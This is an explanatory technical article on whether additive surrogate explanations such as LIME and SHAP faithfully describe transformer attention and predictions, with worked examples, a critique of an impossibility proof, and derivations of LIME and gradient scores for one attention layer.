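# Whether additive surrogate models such as LIME and SHAP faithfully explain transformer attention and predictions

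## What an additive surrogate is and what it would mean for one to be faithful

An additive surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one to explain why it gave a particular answer. The surrogate gives each part of the input a score and predicts the output by adding up the scores of the parts that are present. For a film review that a classifier labels positive, the scores might be 1.2 for "wonderful", 0.1 for "plot" and −0.7 for "slow". LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are the best-known methods for obtaining such scores, and people routinely apply both to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models.

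Transformers combine their inputs through attention, which takes weighted averages. Removing a part affects an average differently from a sum, so some researchers doubt that a list of scores can describe what a transformer does. How serious this mismatch is depends on what users of these methods take the scores to mean, which they often don't specify.

### From words to a prediction

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The original design, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used 512 numbers per token. The transformer then multiplies the embedding by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value.

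To update a token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the text and divides each result by the square root of the key's length. The softmax function turns these raw numbers into attention weights. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total, so that the weights are all positive and sum to 1. The model then averages the value vectors with those weights:

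output for token i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i places on token j and vⱼ is the value vector of token j. If a text has two tokens with equal raw numbers, each gets a weight of 0.5. If one raw number exceeds the other by 1.1, the weights become roughly 0.75 and 0.25. A token's weight thus depends on its company, and adding a token shrinks the shares of the rest.

Each such averaging unit is called an attention head. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side in each of six layers. Each layer joined the heads' results, added them back to the token's vector, and passed the sum through a small feed-forward network. A classifier built this way reads the final vector at one position. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) describes that position as the first token in BERT and the last in GPT-2, two much-studied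 language models from 2018 and 2019. A last layer converts the vector into one number per class. With two classes, the difference between the two numbers is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of one class's probability to the other's. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 per cent, 1 to about 73 per cent, and 2 to about 88 per cent.

### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their scores

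Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote down the form that the two methods share:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ zᵢ

Here z is a mask that shows which parts of the input remain in an altered copy. The entry zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is that part's score, and the constant φ₀ is the surrogate's prediction when all parts are absent.

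*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes the standard version for text in detail. LIME first makes many altered copies of the document. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many distinct words to remove, then which ones, and replaces every occurrence of them with a placeholder token for unknown words. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.

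Next, each copy receives a weight for its closeness to the original, exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is the cosine distance between the copy's mask and the mask of the full text, and ν is a width that sets how fast the weight falls off. If k of d distinct words remain, D is 1 − √(k/d), so the weight depends on how many words were removed, not which ones. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the recorded outputs by weighted least squares, with a mild penalty on large coefficients, and uses the fitted coefficients as the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also capped the number of words in an explanation to keep it readable. For images, they used patches of similar pixels instead of words and greyed out the patches they removed.

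"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, notes that a linear fit may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. It proposes estimating the quality of the fit on the altered copies of the input and showing the estimate to the user.

SHAP starts from the Shapley value, a rule of 1953 from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Begin with an empty input and add the parts one at a time in some order. Note how much the output changes when part i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. As a formula, for n parts in a set N,

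φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where f(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S are present. The second bracket is the effect of adding part i to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before it. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset, over a million of them for a text of 20 words, so practical versions estimate.

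Kernel SHAP, one of these versions, runs the same sort of regression as LIME, but without the penalty and with different weights. A mask that keeps k of n parts gets a weight of (n − 1) / [C(n,k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n,k) is the number of such masks. With four parts, a mask that keeps one or three gets 0.25, and a mask that keeps two gets 0.125. A nearly empty text therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME's weights decline steadily as words are removed. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at those two points.

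Lundberg and Lee defended this choice with a uniqueness theorem. Among additive surrogates, only the one with Shapley values satisfies three conditions together: its scores and constant sum to the model's output on the full input, absent parts score zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes more. The theorem does not guarantee that this surrogate, or any other additive one, tracks the model's output when only some of the text is present.

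### The choices behind a score

Before using either method, someone has to decide what the explanation should measure. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods, including LIME and SHAP, differ only in how they remove parts of the input, which aspect of the model's behaviour they study, and how they summarise the results as scores. These three choices can be combined freely. For text, someone must also decide whether the input parts are tokens, words, sentences or whole documents.

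It is easy to overlook which output is being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the probability of a class, while much of the theory about transformers concerns log-odds, and scores that add up on one scale do not add up on the other. The rule for removing parts of the input causes more trouble. LIME for text replaces removed words with a placeholder. SHAP's original definition averages the output over possible values of the missing parts, given the parts that remain, but implementations mostly ignore the dependence between parts because it is hard to estimate. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions of SHAP agree in general only when the parts are statistically independent. The words of a sentence are strongly dependent. Covert and colleagues argue that conditioning on the remaining parts is the only removal rule consistent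 with the ordinary axioms of probability. Sarpong and Commey are less inclined to favor one rule, and conclude that every method of this kind makes assumptions, which users should report.

### A two-word example

In a simple example, a classifier with a single attention head reads a text of two words, "the" and "good". The value of "the" is 0, the value of "good" is 2, and the head attends equally to both words. The output is the log-odds of a positive review, and it equals the average value of the words present. Removing a word means deleting it from the text, so the output is 1 for both words, 2 for "good" alone, and 0 for "the" alone. The average is undefined for an empty text, so the output is set to 0 by convention.

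"Good" raises the output from 0 to 2 if it is added first and from 0 to 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the mean, 1.5. "The" changes nothing if it is added first and lowers the output from 2 to 1 if it is added second, which averages to −0.5. The scores sum to 1, as they must. Used as a surrogate with φ₀ = 0, they predict 1.5 for the text without "the", but the model gives 2.

"The" gets a negative score, even though its value is 0, because it dilutes "good" by taking half of the attention. The two words together give 1, while their separate effects sum to 2. This shortfall of 1 is an interaction, the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. The Shapley formula splits it evenly, subtracting 0.5 from each word's separate effect.

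A different set of scores fits some of the texts better. Each word's score is how much the model's output falls when only that word is deleted from the full text, which gives 1 for "good" and −1 for "the". The constant is set to 1 so that the surrogate matches the model on the full text.

| Words present | Model | Shapley scores | Single-deletion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "good" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
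| "good" | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| "the" | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| none | 0 (by convention) | 0 | 1 |

The single-deletion scores match the model on every text that contains a word and miss only the empty one, whose output was set by convention. With a third word, however, additive scores can fail even on texts that aren't empty. Suppose the text contains "good" and two occurrences of "the", with each occurrence counted as its own part. Adding one "the" to "good" lowers the output by 1, but adding it to the other "the" leaves the output at 0, so no single score for that "the" can match both changes. More generally, an average whose weights must total 1 generally cannot behave like a sum.

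The same classifier becomes additive under a different removal rule. If we replace each removed word with a placeholder that has value 0 and draws the same attention as the word did, "good" with a placeholder gives 1, "the" with a placeholder gives 0, and two placeholders give 0. Scores of 1 for "good" and 0 for "the" then reproduce all four outputs exactly. This works only because the placeholder draws the same attention as the word it replaces, which nothing guarantees in a trained transformer. But the example shows that additivity depends on the removal rule as well as the model.

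The scale also matters, though its effect is smaller. If we convert the four outputs of the deletion version into probabilities (0.73, 0.88, 0.5 and 0.5), the Shapley values become about 0.31 for "good" and −0.07 for "the". The value for "good" is now about four times the size of the value for "the", up from three times on the log-odds scale.

### Four things a faithful explanation might get right

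The weakest claim is that the scores put the parts in the right order, with higher-scoring parts pushing the output up more. The Shapley values for the two-word text satisfy this claim, since deleting "good" lowers the output and deleting "the" raises it. But if a reader ignores signs and asks which word matters more, "good" scores 1.5 and "the" scores 0.5, even though deleting either word from the text changes the output by exactly 1.

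For many purposes, only the order of the factors by importance matters. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal but need not describe how or why each factor counted against the applicant. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed filling in these notices by computing Shapley values for groups of related factors and naming the groups with the largest values. Such a notice can be accurate even if every Shapley value is wrong, as long as the right factors rank highest.

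A stronger claim is that deleting a part with score φᵢ lowers the output by φᵢ. Leemann and colleagues read SHAP scores this way, as an implicit linear model. Lundberg and Lee themselves presented the scores as coefficients of an explanation model whose outputs should approximate the original's for nearby masks. By that standard, the scores for the two-word text, 1.5 and −0.5, are wrong by half a unit on each single deletion. Numerical fidelity measures this kind of error. A defender of SHAP could object, with some force, that the scores are correct averages over orders and that a Shapley value isn't meant to predict any single deletion, but the standard comes from Lundberg and Lee's own account of SHAP.

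Recovery concerns the data. If labels arise from a sum of word weights and a model learns from them, an explanation with the recovery property would return the original weights. Leemann and colleagues stress this for scientific uses such as drug discovery, where the investigator uses the model to learn about the world. Recovery can fail because the explanation distorts the model or because the model never learned the rule, and the final scores alone are not enough to tell which happened.

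The most ambitious claim is that the explanation shows how the model computes its output. The two-word classifier works by averaging, but a reader couldn't infer that from the scores 1.5 and −0.5, because a lookup table with the same four outputs would receive identical scores. However well a surrogate does on them, tests that compare outputs on altered inputs can't distinguish models that produce the same outputs in different ways.

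Formal definitions of faithfulness mostly concern a model's outputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the observed effects of the interventions to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered or explicitly allowed for the altered inputs. The Shapley values of the two-word text meet the first condition at a tolerance of 0.5 but not at 0.4. The second condition addresses the common worry that deleting words produces broken text, on which a model's behaviour means little.

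Shanklin and colleagues compared eight published criteria and found that they differ in what an explanation is taken to mean, which altered inputs are tested, and how the results are combined. Three of the best-known criteria can disagree with one another about which of two explanations is more faithful. One measures the squared error in predicted changes, another tests whether the selected words alone sustain the prediction (sufficiency), and a third tests whether removing them destroys it (comprehensiveness). Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the concept of faithfulness itself, which leaves these choices open, and do not expect better measurement to remove it.

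The two-word text confirms this. Both sets of scores in the table above rank "good" first, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness cannot separate them. Over the two single deletions, the mean squared error is 0 for the single-deletion scores and 0.25 for the Shapley values. If the empty text is added as a third test of equal weight, the Shapley values have the lower error, 0.17 compared with 0.33. Calling one set of scores "more faithful" therefore conveys very little unless the masks are specified.

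### Faithful and convincing

None of these claims depends on whether an explanation looks sensible, a quality that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the highlighting reveals the model's errors, even though the highlighted text has nothing to do with the prediction. They therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness.

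Some measurements support separating faithfulness from agreement with human annotations. *ICE* (2026) compared the two for explanations of three language models on e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and found no correlation, with coefficients below 0.04 in absolute value. It evaluated attention-based and gradient-based scores, so the result is not direct evidence about LIME or SHAP. The faithfulness estimates also depended on the removal rule. Deletion gave higher faithfulness than the alternative rule on short film-review sentences, but lower faithfulness for most models on long reviews.

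Jacovi and Goldberg point out that word-by-word heat-maps of every kind assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption, and the two-word classifier violates it. They argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a search for counterexamples will always succeed. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

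### Attention weights as a rival

A transformer's attention weights already look like an explanation. Each weight belongs to a token, lies between 0 and 1, and is used in the model's computation. Researchers can read the weights without altering copies of the input, choosing a rule for removing tokens, or fitting a surrogate. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in the original transformer paper that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they found heads that appeared to follow the syntax of the sentence. Many researchers have since used the weights to explain predictions, and others have disputed the practice since at least 2019.

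Attention weights and surrogate scores measure different things. In the two-word text, attention gives "the" and "good" 0.5 each, while their Shapley values are −0.5 and 1.5. An attention weight is the share a token receives and doesn't reflect the value that the share multiplies. It is also never negative, so it cannot mark a word as evidence against the prediction. A full transformer has many heads and layers, so getting one number per word requires a choice about how to merge them. Lopardo and colleagues point out that averaging over heads and taking the maximum can lead to very different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold the weights to the same tests as any surrogate, since they think the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other.

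## A proof that attention cannot represent a sum, and what it assumes

In the two-word classifier, an average failed to behave like a sum. Leemann and colleagues proved that the same failure affects every transformer of a simplified kind, whatever its parameters. The additive models in their proof have the form

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

where F is the log-odds for a text with tokens t₁ to tₙ, b is a constant, and wᵢ(t) is the weight of token t at position i. This includes the more familiar case in which a word has the same weight wherever it stands. No choice of parameters makes a simplified one-layer transformer equal to such a model on every text up to a maximum length of two or more tokens. The only exceptions are additive models whose weights are all zero after the first position, which leaves constants and functions of the first token alone. It follows that if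 a transformer of this kind responds to anything beyond the first token, no additive model matches it on every text.

### The argument from repetition

The proof needs only texts that repeat one token. Suppose "good" has a non-zero weight somewhere after the first position, and a text consists of k copies of it. The simplified transformer has no position embeddings, so every copy starts from the same embedding and has the same query, key and value. The raw attention numbers all equal some number s, and softmax turns each of them into

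exp(s) / (k · exp(s)) = 1/k

The head then averages k copies of the same value vector v with weights of 1/k, which gives v. The readout position also carries forward its own embedding, which is the embedding of "good" for any k. The rest of the model therefore receives the same inputs whatever k is, so the log-odds cannot change with k. In the additive model, however, the kth copy changes the log-odds by wₖ("good"), which is nonzero for at least one k above 1. Adding heads doesn't remove the contradiction, since each head returns its own value vector unchanged.

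Leemann and colleagues extend the result to any number of layers by induction. Suppose all positions hold the same vector at a layer's input, and this vector is the same for k copies as for k − 1. By the argument above, the layer's output has both properties too. The embeddings have both properties, so every layer's output does too, up to the readout. In GPT-style models, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. This changes the weights at position i to 1/i but leaves the average at v.

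The classifier from the two-word example, in which "good" has value 2, "the" has value 0 and both draw equal attention, shows the contradiction. It outputs 2 for both "good" and "good good". An additive model with one weight per word can match both only if its constant is 2 and its weight for "good" is 0. The classifier outputs 1 for "good the", so the weight for "the" must be −1. The additive model then outputs 1 for "the" alone, but the classifier outputs 0. Letting the weights vary with position doesn't remove the contradiction. To match "good" and "good good", the weight for "good" in second position must be 0. To match "the" alone, the constant plus the weight for "the" in first position must be 0. The additive model therefore outputs 0 for "the good", but the classifier outputs 1.

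Leemann and colleagues report the same pattern in a four-layer BERT. Its log-odds were 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". An additive model with position-dependent weights that matches these four outputs would predict −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT's output was 0.0, close to the average of its outputs for each word alone.

All of this concerns the size of the log-odds, not the predicted class. If the constant is 0, the average of a text's word weights has the same sign as their sum, because the two differ only by the factor n. A classifier that averages and one that adds would therefore predict the same class for every review, but with different confidence. For ten copies of "good", the average is still 2, or a probability of 88 per cent, while the sum is 20, or a probability of almost 100 per cent.

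### Position embeddings

Real transformers add position embeddings, which break the first step of the proof because two copies of "good" no longer start out identical. Suppose one of the added numbers is the token's position. A head that attends equally to all n tokens then averages the numbers from 1 to n and gets (n + 1)/2, which determines n. The sum of the word weights is n times their average, so a later step could recover the sum by multiplying.

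Leemann and colleagues accept that a transformer could in theory tell texts of different lengths apart in this way. But they argue that the feed-forward network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens with a limit of 1,024 tokens per text allows about 10 to the power of 4,585 texts. By a bound from learning theory, a two-layer feed-forward network of BERT's size can represent at most about 35 million input-output pairs, up to a constant factor. They conclude that undoing the softmax is impossible in realistic settings and that position embeddings can be neglected.

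This is a plausibility argument, not a proof. The bound limits how many inputs a network can match when the required outputs are arbitrary, but the outputs of a sum are highly structured. A linear model with one weight for each of the 30,000 vocabulary items gives the right sum for all of those texts, although the same counting argument would seem to rule it out. The network also doesn't have to treat each text separately, because the average and the length determine the sum.

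*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of what a transformer needs to overcome this limitation. It starts from the same obstacle. Without position embeddings, a transformer produces the same output for a text and for that text written twice in a row, though every word count has doubled. The obstacle doesn't apply to proportions, because doubling leaves them unchanged. The paper then shows that marking the last position is enough to make counting possible.

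In their construction, the last token attends almost entirely to copies of itself. If the text contains c copies, each gets a weight of about 1/c. The mark on the last position lets the feed-forward network read off this weight and invert it to get c. The network's width must grow in proportion to the maximum length of the text, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that slower growth would make the inversion too inaccurate. Long texts therefore need a wide network, but this growth is far slower than the exponential growth in the counting argument.

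They also prove that exact counting gets harder once the vocabulary has more words than the embedding has dimensions. This difficulty doesn't apply to additive models, because they need only one running total, while the counting task requires a separate count for each word someone might ask about.

### A separate start token

BERT puts a special start token in front of every text. Leemann and colleagues treat this token as an ordinary one in their analysis. But the proof relies on texts that contain only copies of one token, and "good good" with a start token in front is not such a text.

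The difference matters even in the simplest classifier. Give the start token a value of 0 and let it draw the same attention as any word. For k copies of "good", the average is now

2k / (k + 1)

which is 1 for one copy, 1.33 for two, 1.5 for three and 1.6 for four. The output depends on the number of copies, so the central step of the proof fails.

These outputs are not a sum, because the second "good" adds only a third of what the first one added. But the start token's share of the attention is 1/(k + 1), and dividing 2k/(k + 1) by this share gives 2k, which is a sum. The same division works for any text of n words if the head attends equally to every token, because the average is then the total of the values divided by n + 1. A standard feed-forward network cannot divide exactly over a continuous range, but a wide enough one can match any finite table of values, and only finitely many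 texts exist up to a given length. So some parameters do let a model with a start token represent a sum for texts up to that length, if its feed-forward network is wide enough.

The start token also resolves an apparent conflict between two theorems. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that the first layer of a GPT-style model can recover each token's position without position embeddings. Leemann and colleagues prove that such a model gives the same output however many times a token is repeated. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), the model can recover positions by attending equally to all tokens so far and reading off the start token's contribution, which is 1/t at position t. A text made only of identical tokens has no distinct start token,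 so the model cannot recover positions this way.

Small transformers learn to use the start token in roughly this way. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models without position embeddings to report how often each token occurred in a sequence of ten, drawn from an alphabet of 32. With a start token, one softmax model reached 99.9 per cent accuracy with only two hidden neurons in its feed-forward network. Each token's attention to the start token varied with that token's count. Without a start token, softmax models came close to 100 per cent only when the embedding dimension and the number of hidden neurons both exceeded the size of the alphabet. Behrens and colleagues attribute the difference to normalisation. Attention weights sum to 1, so averaging leaves any signal that all tokens share unchanged, and that signal carries no information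 about counts. However, all their sequences had the same length, so the models never had to adjust for length.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger positive result for yes-or-no decisions. It considers softmax transformers with a marker at the end of the text instead of the beginning, no position embeddings, and no restriction to earlier tokens. These transformers can decide any inequality between polynomials in the word counts, and any logical combination of such inequalities. One example multiplies the counts of "nvidia", "intel" and "deal", adds and subtracts multiples of other counts, and tests whether the result exceeds 10. An additive classifier only compares a weighted sum of counts with a threshold, so a transformer of this kind can assign every text to the same class as the classifier does. But the theorem concerns only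 whether the output is positive, so it doesn't show that the log-odds themselves can equal a sum.

### Why trained models may still fail to add

Training may not find suitable parameters, even if they exist. In the classifier with a start token, the start token's share of attention falls by about 0.008 when the number of "good" tokens rises from 10 to 11, but by only about 0.0001 when it rises from 100 to 101. A sum has to rise by the same amount both times, so the later parts of the model must amplify smaller and smaller differences as the text grows.

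In a long enough text, the differences become too small for the computer's arithmetic to represent. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a text with a copy that repeats its last token once more. They prove that if the influence of position fades with distance, the model's final vectors for the two texts become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer. Once rounding makes the vectors equal, the model must miscount at least one of the texts. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits, and varied digits delayed the effect. A version of the impossibility result therefore holds for models with position embeddings too, but only for long texts, and the effect appears soonest in repetitive ones.

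Trained models have also struggled with sequence lengths they did not see in training. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count in sequences of 50 tokens, and the error rose steeply as soon as the test sequences were longer. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, found that transformers with one or two layers struggled to extend counting beyond the training range. Four-layer models succeeded, but different forms of counting required different position embeddings. Counting is not quite the same task as adding fixed weights, so these failures are indirect evidence. Leemann and colleagues tested addition itself, on unmodified models, in the training experiments they ran alongside their proof.

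Together, these results support a weaker claim than the theorem's wording suggests. Transformers with position embeddings or a start token can in principle represent sums over texts of different lengths, but they may well not learn to.

### Masked copies of a single text

The theorem concerns a single set of weights that must hold for all texts. LIME and SHAP compute new scores for each text, and those scores only have to fit masked copies of that text. If no word occurs twice in the original, masking by deletion cannot create a repeated word, so the contradictory pairs in the proof never arise.

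Leemann and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the mismatch that additive explanations of transformers "cannot possess high fidelity". This doesn't follow, because the theorem sets no lower bound on the error of a local surrogate. Two functions can differ on some text and still nearly agree on the masked copies of another text. The theorem bears more directly on whether an explanation can recover the weights that produced the labels. If labels come from a sum of word weights over texts of varying length, a transformer that satisfies the proof's assumptions cannot represent that rule, so no method that explains the transformer faithfully could return the original weights.

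The proof depends on texts varying in length. If every text has exactly n tokens, an average is just a sum divided by a constant. A one-layer transformer can then output the sum of the weights by attending equally to all tokens and giving each token a value of n times its weight in the additive model. The obstacle can therefore arise when words are removed by deletion, which shortens the text, but not when they are replaced, which keeps the length fixed.

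The effect of deletion is easy to calculate for one attention layer with a linear readout. Let αᵢ be the attention weight of word i in the full text, and let cᵢ be the log-odds that the model would give if word i received all the attention. Leaving aside any constant, the output for the full text is A = Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ. Assume that the readout position and its query stay the same. If someone deletes a set of words D with a combined attention weight of α_D, the softmax divides the remaining weights by 1 − α_D so that they sum to 1 again. The output then falls by

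[ Σ over i in D of αᵢ (cᵢ − A) ] / (1 − α_D)

The numerator is additive, since each word contributes a fixed score of αᵢ(cᵢ − A). The denominator, which is the share of attention left after the deletion, causes all of the departure from additivity. Leemann and colleagues use the same change of denominator to describe deletion when they develop an alternative surrogate that models the softmax.

As long as some attention remains, the denominator is positive, so the fixed scores give the right direction of change for any set of deleted words. Only the size is wrong, and the error grows with the amount of attention the deletion removes. In a text of 20 words with equal attention, deleting one word multiplies the additive effect by 1.05, deleting ten doubles it, and deleting 19 multiplies it by 20. Scores that are exactly right for single deletions would understate the effect of deleting ten words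 by nearly half. This is a problem for Kernel SHAP if the user removes words by deleting them, because its regression gives nearly empty copies as much weight as nearly complete ones. A surrogate would do well if it only had to predict the effect of deleting a word or two from a long text, unless those words held much of the attention.

Replacement behaves differently, as it did in the two-word example. Suppose again that each placeholder draws exactly the attention of the word it replaces. The denominator of the softmax stays the same for every masked copy, and the output is

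c* + Σᵢ zᵢ αᵢ (cᵢ − c*)

where c* is the log-odds that the model would give if placeholders received all the attention, and zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is not. This is an additive surrogate with a constant of c* and a score of αᵢ(cᵢ − c*) for each word, and it is exact for every mask.

The condition of equal attention is demanding because the same placeholder, if it stands in for every word, has to draw as much attention as "wonderful" in one position and as "the" in another. For example, both words in the text "good great" might have a value of 2 and the placeholder a value of 0. If the placeholder draws as much attention as the words do, the outputs for two, one and no words are 2, 1 and 0, so the output is a sum in which each word adds 1. If each word draws three times the attention of the placeholder, the outputs are 2, 1.5 and 0. Each word alone then raises the output by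 1.5, but the two together raise it by 2 instead of 3.

LIME for text can either delete words or replace them with a placeholder. By default, its software deletes them, which shortens the text and changes the denominator of the softmax. The optional placeholder, which Lopardo and colleagues describe, keeps the text length fixed. This removes the particular obstacle in the proof, but the surrogate can still fit badly when the placeholder and the words it replaces receive different attention weights. SHAP may have either problem, depending on how the user removes words. Additional layers add sources of error under both removal rules. A placeholder in the first layer changes the vectors of the words around it, and so changes the attention weights in the second layer. The feed-forward networks can also respond to two words jointly, independently of the softmax.

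## What LIME and gradients compute on an attention layer

For a single attention layer, Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas that express the scores LIME and gradient methods give each word in terms of the model's parameters. The formulas show what goes into a score and what an attention weight leaves out. LIME fits a surrogate model to masked copies of the text, while gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's embedding. Both produce one number per word.

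### The classifier

The model predicts whether a film review is positive. It has one layer of attention heads and no feed-forward network. Unlike the simplified transformer in the impossibility proof, it has position embeddings and a separate start token, whose query determines all the attention weights. It pads every text to length T_max, which was 256 in the experiments. The padding has the same embedding as the placeholder for unknown words.

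A last linear layer turns each head's average into a number, and the model averages these numbers over the heads. A result above 0 means a positive review. Because the last layer is linear, the output with one head is again

A = Σₜ αₜ cₜ

where cₜ, the output if token t received all the attention, is the token's readout, and the sum runs over all T_max positions, padding included.

### The gradient

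With one head, the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding of token t is

αₜ r + αₜ (cₜ − A) m

Here r is the direction of change in the embedding that raises the token's readout fastest, and m is the direction that raises its raw attention score fastest. r comes from the value matrix and the last layer, while m comes from the key matrix and the start token's query, divided by the square root of the key dimension. With several heads, the gradient is the average of this expression over the heads.

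The part αₜ r describes the effect of changing the token's content while its attention stays fixed, and the other part describes the effect of giving the token more attention. Extra attention raises the output only if the token's readout is above the current average A, and has no effect if the two are equal.

In the experiments, this gradient has 128 numbers per token, which users must condense into a single score. Common choices are the mean, the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean length, and the dot product with the embedding, known as gradient × input. With one head, r is the same for every token, so αₜ r differs between tokens only through the attention weight. The absolute sum and the length are never negative, and when αₜ r dominates the gradient, they rank words exactly as attention does. Lopardo and colleagues think the dependence on αₜ partly explains why gradient scores correlate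 with attention weights, but they caution that this may not hold in deeper models.

Gradient × input behaves differently. If sₜ is the raw attention number of token t, before the softmax, the score works out to

αₜ cₜ + sₜ αₜ (cₜ − A)

The product αₜ cₜ is the token's actual contribution to the output. The other term is αₜ (cₜ − A), the score that gave the right direction of change for deletions, but here it is multiplied by sₜ, which can be positive or negative. Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.20 and a readout of −3 in a text whose output is 0.5. The two terms sum to −1.30 if sₜ is 1, but to +0.10 if sₜ is −1.

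Adding the same constant to every raw attention score, before the softmax, leaves the attention weights and the model's outputs unchanged, but it changes gradient × input computed on those scores. Two classifiers with identical outputs on every text can therefore get different attributions from gradient × input. LIME would give both the same attributions, apart from sampling noise, because it uses only the model's outputs.

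### The limits of LIME's scores

LIME samples its masked copies at random, so its scores vary from run to run. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) proves that the scores approach fixed limits as the number of copies grows, and derives a formula for these limits that covers any bounded model. The guarantee is of little use at LIME's default settings of 5,000 copies and a width ν of 0.25, because the number of copies it requires contains a factor of about 10⁶⁹. In the paper's experiments, though, scores at the default settings came close to the predicted limits.

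The formula becomes much simpler if ν is so large that every copy counts equally. Up to terms that shrink as the number of distinct words grows,

score of word j ≈ 3 × (average output when word j is kept − average output when a typical word is kept)

If the output averages 1.5 over the copies that keep "wonderful" and 1.1 over the copies that keep a typical word, "wonderful" scores 1.2.

The factor of 3 comes from the sampling. LIME chooses how many words to remove uniformly at random, so in a long text, about two-thirds of the copies that keep one given word also keep any other given word. Suppose a model outputs 1 if "wonderful" is present and 0 if it is not. Its average output is 1 over the copies that keep "wonderful" and 2/3 over the copies that keep another word. The difference is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives a score of 1.

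Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the limit in this case is exactly 1 for the word that matters and 0 for all the others. They also prove that a word's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each, so LIME recovers the weights of any model that adds up a weight for each word present. If a model responds only when two words occur together, their formula gives each of the two about 0.5 and the other words almost 0.

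LIME recovers each word's contribution less exactly when the model normalises its input. Mardaoui and Garreau also studied a linear model of word frequencies, rescaled so that their squares sum to 1. Removing some words increases the rescaled frequencies of the others, much as it increases the remaining shares in a softmax. LIME's scores were about 1.36 times each word's contribution to the output, which preserved the contributions' relative sizes.

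A very large ν is far from LIME's default width of 0.25. At the default, a copy with half its words removed counts about half as much as a nearly complete copy, and a copy with 90 per cent removed counts about 2 per cent as much. Changing the width can change the sign of a word's score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" scored negative at a width near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. If a model is exactly additive on the masked copies, the width makes no difference, because the same scores fit every copy perfectly.

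### LIME's scores on the attention layer

Lopardo and colleagues applied these limits to their classifier, with removal by replacement. For a text of distinct words, their theorem gives

LIME score ≈ 3/2 × average over heads of (α c − α_h c_h)

where α and c are the word's attention weight and readout, and c_h is the readout of a placeholder in the same position. The weight α_h is the attention that this placeholder would draw in a text made up entirely of placeholders. Each score thus compares what the word contributes with what its replacement would contribute.

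Suppose a layer has one head, where a word has an attention weight of 0.20 and a readout of −3, and the placeholder has a weight of 0.05 and a readout of 1. The word contributes −0.60 and the placeholder 0.05, a difference of −0.65, and the word's LIME score is about −0.98. An explanation based on attention would give the word +0.20. The table adds three other words, with the same values for the placeholder.

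| Word | Attention weight | Readout | Contribution | LIME score by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dreadful" | 0.20 | −3 | −0.60 | −0.975 |
| "the" | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.075 |
| "fine" | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "superb" | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.225 |

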